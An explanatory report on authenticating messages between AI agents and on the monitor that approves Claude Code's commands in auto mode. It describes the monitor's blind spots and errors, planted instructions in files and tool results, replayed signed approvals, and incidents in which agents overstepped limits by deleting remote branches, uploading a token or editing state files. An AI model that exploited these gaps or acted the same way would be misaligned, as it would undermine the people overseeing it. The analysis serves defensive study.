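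Correcting a typo or changing a line break, however, invalidates a signature, and if someone copies the text without the signature, nothing in the copy shows that it was signed. A watermark often survives both small edits and copying.

Anyone can check a signature because the key for checking it is public. But the secret used to detect a green-list watermark would also let its holder produce marked text, so a company can't simply publish it. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to its detector for marked text but offers a free public checker for the signed labels that Claude attaches to image files. These labels follow the C2PA standard, which camera makers and photo-editing companies also use to record where a file came from. Converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can strip the label.

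C2PA labels attach to files, so Claude doesn't add one to a plain text message from one agent to another. For messages sent over the web, the Internet Engineering Task Force published a general standard called HTTP Message Signatures in 2024. It lets the sender choose which parts of a message to sign, so the receiver has to check that the signature covers the instruction and not just the address.

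### What a signed message between agents proves

Suppose the agent with the full disk gets a message from a second agent that manages the company's storage. The message reads "the old backups can go" and has a valid signature. The signature shows that someone with the storage agent's key signed exactly those words. An outsider who controls a web page can't produce such a message, however well the page imitates the storage agent's style.

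The signature doesn't show when the storage agent sent the message or which backups it was about. Someone could record a genuine approval and send it again next month. To prevent this, the signed content has to include the recipient, the time, an identifier for the task and a number that the receiver accepts only once.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the storage agent's model came up with the sentence. A model doesn't normally handle keys. The software around it signs whatever the model outputs, so the signature is just as valid if the model copied the sentence from a planted file. In that case, signing could even make the attack more effective by turning an anonymous instruction into a verified message from a known agent.

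The company's rules have to settle separately whether the storage agent may approve deletions at all. It would be better if the storage agent passed on the user's original request with the user's signature. The receiving software could then compare the deletion with that request instead of relying on the storage agent's account of it.

### What a monitor can learn from them

A watermark does little to help a monitor tell an agent's own text from an attack. If the agent runs on Claude, a long enough report by the agent will carry Claude's mark. A request the user drafted with Claude, or a web page an attacker wrote with it, will carry the same mark. Anthropic says the mark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat, so a detector can't tell these texts apart.

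Detecting Anthropic's text watermark does not prove that Claude wrote the text. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated can also trigger detection. Anthropic adds that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own words to register, so detection depends on the length of the text and how much Claude changed.

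If 50 of 1,000 passages, each 200 tokens long, come from a marked model, a detector as accurate as OpenAI's on unedited text would find 40 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 950, so about one flag in five would be false. Even a correct flag doesn't show whether the passage is dangerous, since a model can write both harmful and harmless commands.

A watermark might be more useful for checking a large collection of old transcripts, for example to confirm that text attributed to the monitor's own model didn't come from another company's model. It would be less useful for telling one Claude model from another, because Anthropic describes its detector as estimating whether Claude was involved, not which version. A developer that still has logs of the tokens each model produced can check directly which model wrote the text.

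Signatures work well for short, exact text, where watermarks work worst. Before an agent deletes a folder, software could show the user the full command and sign the user's approval together with the command, the task identifier and the time. If the agent then changed the folder name in the command, the signature check would fail before the command ran. The software has to do this check itself, because an attacker can type the words "signature valid" into a transcript. A valid signature establishes who approved which command, but the monitor still has to judge whether the command is safe and whether the user was told what was in the folder.

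## Claude Code's approval classifier and what it is not shown

In Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor decides before a command runs whether the command is safe and whether the user approved it. Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a research preview that reduces risk without eliminating it. In August, it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans.

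Before auto mode, users either approved most commands and file changes by hand or turned the checks off. They approved 93 per cent of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. These agents were trying to help but did more than the user wanted. Anthropic tuned auto mode's monitor, which it calls a classifier, to catch both such overreach and honest mistakes.

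### One command from proposal to verdict

Suppose the agent with the full disk runs in Claude Code. The user writes "free up some space", and the agent lists some folders, then proposes deleting one called "backups", which is outside the project it is working on.

Claude Code first checks the rules that the user or the company has written, according to *Permission modes* in Anthropic's product documentation. A rule can block a command, make Claude Code ask the user, or allow the command without further review. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier. Narrow permissions still apply, and Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that they can let a destructive argument through.

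If no rule applies, Claude Code allows most read-only actions and most edits to files inside the project. So the agent could list the folders without review, but the deletion goes to the classifier.

The classifier starts with a quick check, in which a language model instructed to err on the side of blocking produces a single token meaning block or allow. If the model allows the command, the command runs. If it flags the command, it reads the same input again, with only the final instruction changed, and reasons before it answers. The software can therefore reuse most of the processing from the quick check.

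The default rules block irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, so the quick check should flag the deletion. The slower check then tests whether an exception applies or the user authorised this particular action. "Free up some space" doesn't name the backups, and the classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, so the slower check should block the command too.

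Claude Code tells the agent that the command was blocked, and the agent has to find a safer route without working around the block. If the user replies "delete the backups folder", that should clear the command to run. Some rules, including the one against sending company data outside the company, apply whatever the user writes. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

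### The agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and a file of project instructions called CLAUDE.md. The software removes the agent's prose, the descriptions it attaches to its tool calls, and everything the tools returned. The documentation covers the case where Claude Code itself sends the request for review. In many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the review, and the documentation doesn't describe which inputs the classifier receives in those sessions.

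Removing the agent's prose prevents the classifier from relying on the agent's account of its own actions. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a folder was its own. The classifier has to look for the approval in the user's messages instead. It also reads the command in a separate request, which should avoid much of the leniency that occurs when a model reviews its own actions in the same conversation.

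This makes some approvals harder to interpret. If the agent asks in prose whether it may delete the backups and the user replies "yes, go ahead", the classifier isn't shown the question that the user is answering. Anthropic tells users to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a forced change would overwrite.

### Tool results

The classifier is not shown tool results, so text that an outsider plants in them cannot mislead it. If a file contains the planted line "the old backups can go", the agent may treat it as permission and try to delete the backups. The classifier never reads the file and compares the deletion only with what the user asked for.

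The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where the details of a command came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the name in a list or made it up. The classifier also can't read the output of a command that shows whether a repository is public, although that determines whether the agent may upload confidential code to it. And if a command deletes the folder a variable refers to, the classifier may not be able to identify the folder, in which case it blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path.

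Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier do worse on a set of real overreaching actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and exposes the classifier to less of the agent's framing. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things users plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. If it used the same 52 actions as for its published error rates, small differences could be due to chance.

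The classifier still sees some text of uncertain origin. A command can contain words that the agent copied from a web page, and a user can paste in an article without reading all of it. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, which often comes with the project's repository, so the user may not have written it. By contrast, Claude Code ignores auto-mode settings stored in a repository, because the repository could otherwise supply its own exceptions.

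The user label can be misleading too. When an agent delegates part of its task to a subagent, the subagent's conversation opens with the main agent's instruction, labelled as a user message. Everything the subagent does to carry out that instruction then looks as if the user had requested it. Claude Code therefore has the classifier review the instruction before the subagent starts, when it is still recognisable as the main agent's choice. The classifier also reviews the subagent's work when it finishes, in case something the subagent read has misled it.

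### A separate check on what the agent reads

The agent still needs the tool results to do its work, so a separate probe scans them first. If a result looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe leaves the text in place but adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should keep to the user's request. To succeed, a planted instruction has to influence the agent despite any warning, and the resulting command has to get past a classifier that never read the instruction.

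Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of the whole arrangement, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with the permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent, or two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The agents resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the test shows very little about how much the probe and the classifier add.

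### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors itself, and published these figures with its explanation of the design:

| Test | Actions | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary actions, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

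The slower check runs only on actions that the quick check has flagged, so it can't catch any that the quick check missed. It removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but it also releases about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the quick check stopped. The classifier therefore flagged more than half of the missed 17 per cent, then let them through after reasoning about them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted apparent approval without checking whether it covered the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), which doesn't authorise overwriting the history of a shared repository. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

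The 17 per cent corresponds to 9 of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The 6.6 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic also tuned the quick check on its set of overreaching actions, so the classifier may do worse on new ones. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

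A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, because the agent continues after a block. If 0.4 per cent of harmless actions are blocked and the errors are independent, a session with 200 harmless actions would have about a 55 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

### The comparison with human approval

For the August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. It would have allowed 6 that the testers refused.

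The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. This supports the idea that constant requests wear people down.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show whether people or the classifier wrongly refused more harmless ones. It also compares auto mode with typical approval habits. Anthropic conceded in its earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

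Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that it missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

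### A harder test by outside researchers

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the original version on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for a clean-up task wasn't available, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. On those tasks, auto mode missed 92.9 per cent of the unauthorised actions.

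Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked only 29.7 per cent of the unauthorised ones, and it also blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones. Its verdicts on these tasks were therefore almost no help in telling whether the agent had exceeded its authority. One reason may be that the classifier was not given tool results, which often show which jobs or branches belong to the user.

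Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's or predict the error rate in ordinary use. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (November 2026) tested the permission checkers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks. Its proposed remedy is to state what the user has authorised.

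### The case for showing a monitor more

Anthropic has since changed the classifier in response to a two-week pilot in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. The main change was to give the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Anthropic also added rules for handling data. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to false alarms.

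None of this required giving the classifier the agent's prose or the raw tool results. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the repository and gives the classifier a short report on the kinds of changes there. An outsider has much less room to plant a message in that report than in a web page.

OpenAI gives its equivalent monitor considerably more information. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews a Codex agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works. The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look things up itself, but rarely does. Like Claude Code's classifier, it doesn't read the agent's hidden reasoning.

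*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic overreaching actions and approved 99.1 per cent of the requests in a sample of OpenAI's own traffic. Anthropic's classifier caught 83 per cent in a test on real overreaching actions. Because the tests differed in this way and the two systems review different kinds of request, the figures can't show which choice of inputs is better. The paper also reports that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands that the user hadn't approved.

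Neither monitor uses the agent's private reasoning, which may reveal an intention that its actions conceal. If the agent in the example had reasoned that the user would probably object to losing the backups, that would be a strong reason to block the deletion. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, recommends monitoring such reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that this may not remain possible. Anthropic regards its classifier and the monitoring of reasoning as complementary. The classifier can stop a harmful action even if the agent hides its reasons, and a monitor that reads reasoning can catch a harmful plan whose individual steps look harmless.

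Written reasoning may become less useful, however. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, which makes it riskier for a monitor to rely on actions alone.

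### A Claude model reviewing a Claude model

The classifier and the agent come from the same model family. At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the agent on either Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, so the same model sometimes served as both agent and reviewer. The default classifier model is now Sonnet 5. If that isn't available, Claude Code generally uses the agent's model instead.

Anthropic's published tests don't show whether the classifier is more lenient towards Claude's actions than towards similar actions by other companies' models, because all 52 overreaching actions came from Claude. The November study can't show this either. Each product reviewed its own agent's actions, so the effect of changing the reviewer can't be separated from the effect of changing the author. Khullar and colleagues found only slight favouritism in fresh conversations, which is reassuring, but they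 tested older models on patches, not on commands that might exceed a user's permission.

A reviewer from the same family as the agent could also make the same mistakes without favouring it. Both might read "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, because similar training led them to interpret requests similarly. Anthropic could check this by giving the same 52 actions and user messages to a reviewer from another company. If that reviewer caught most of the nine actions the classifier missed, without blocking many more harmless ones, a shared reading of the user's words would be a likely cause of the misses.
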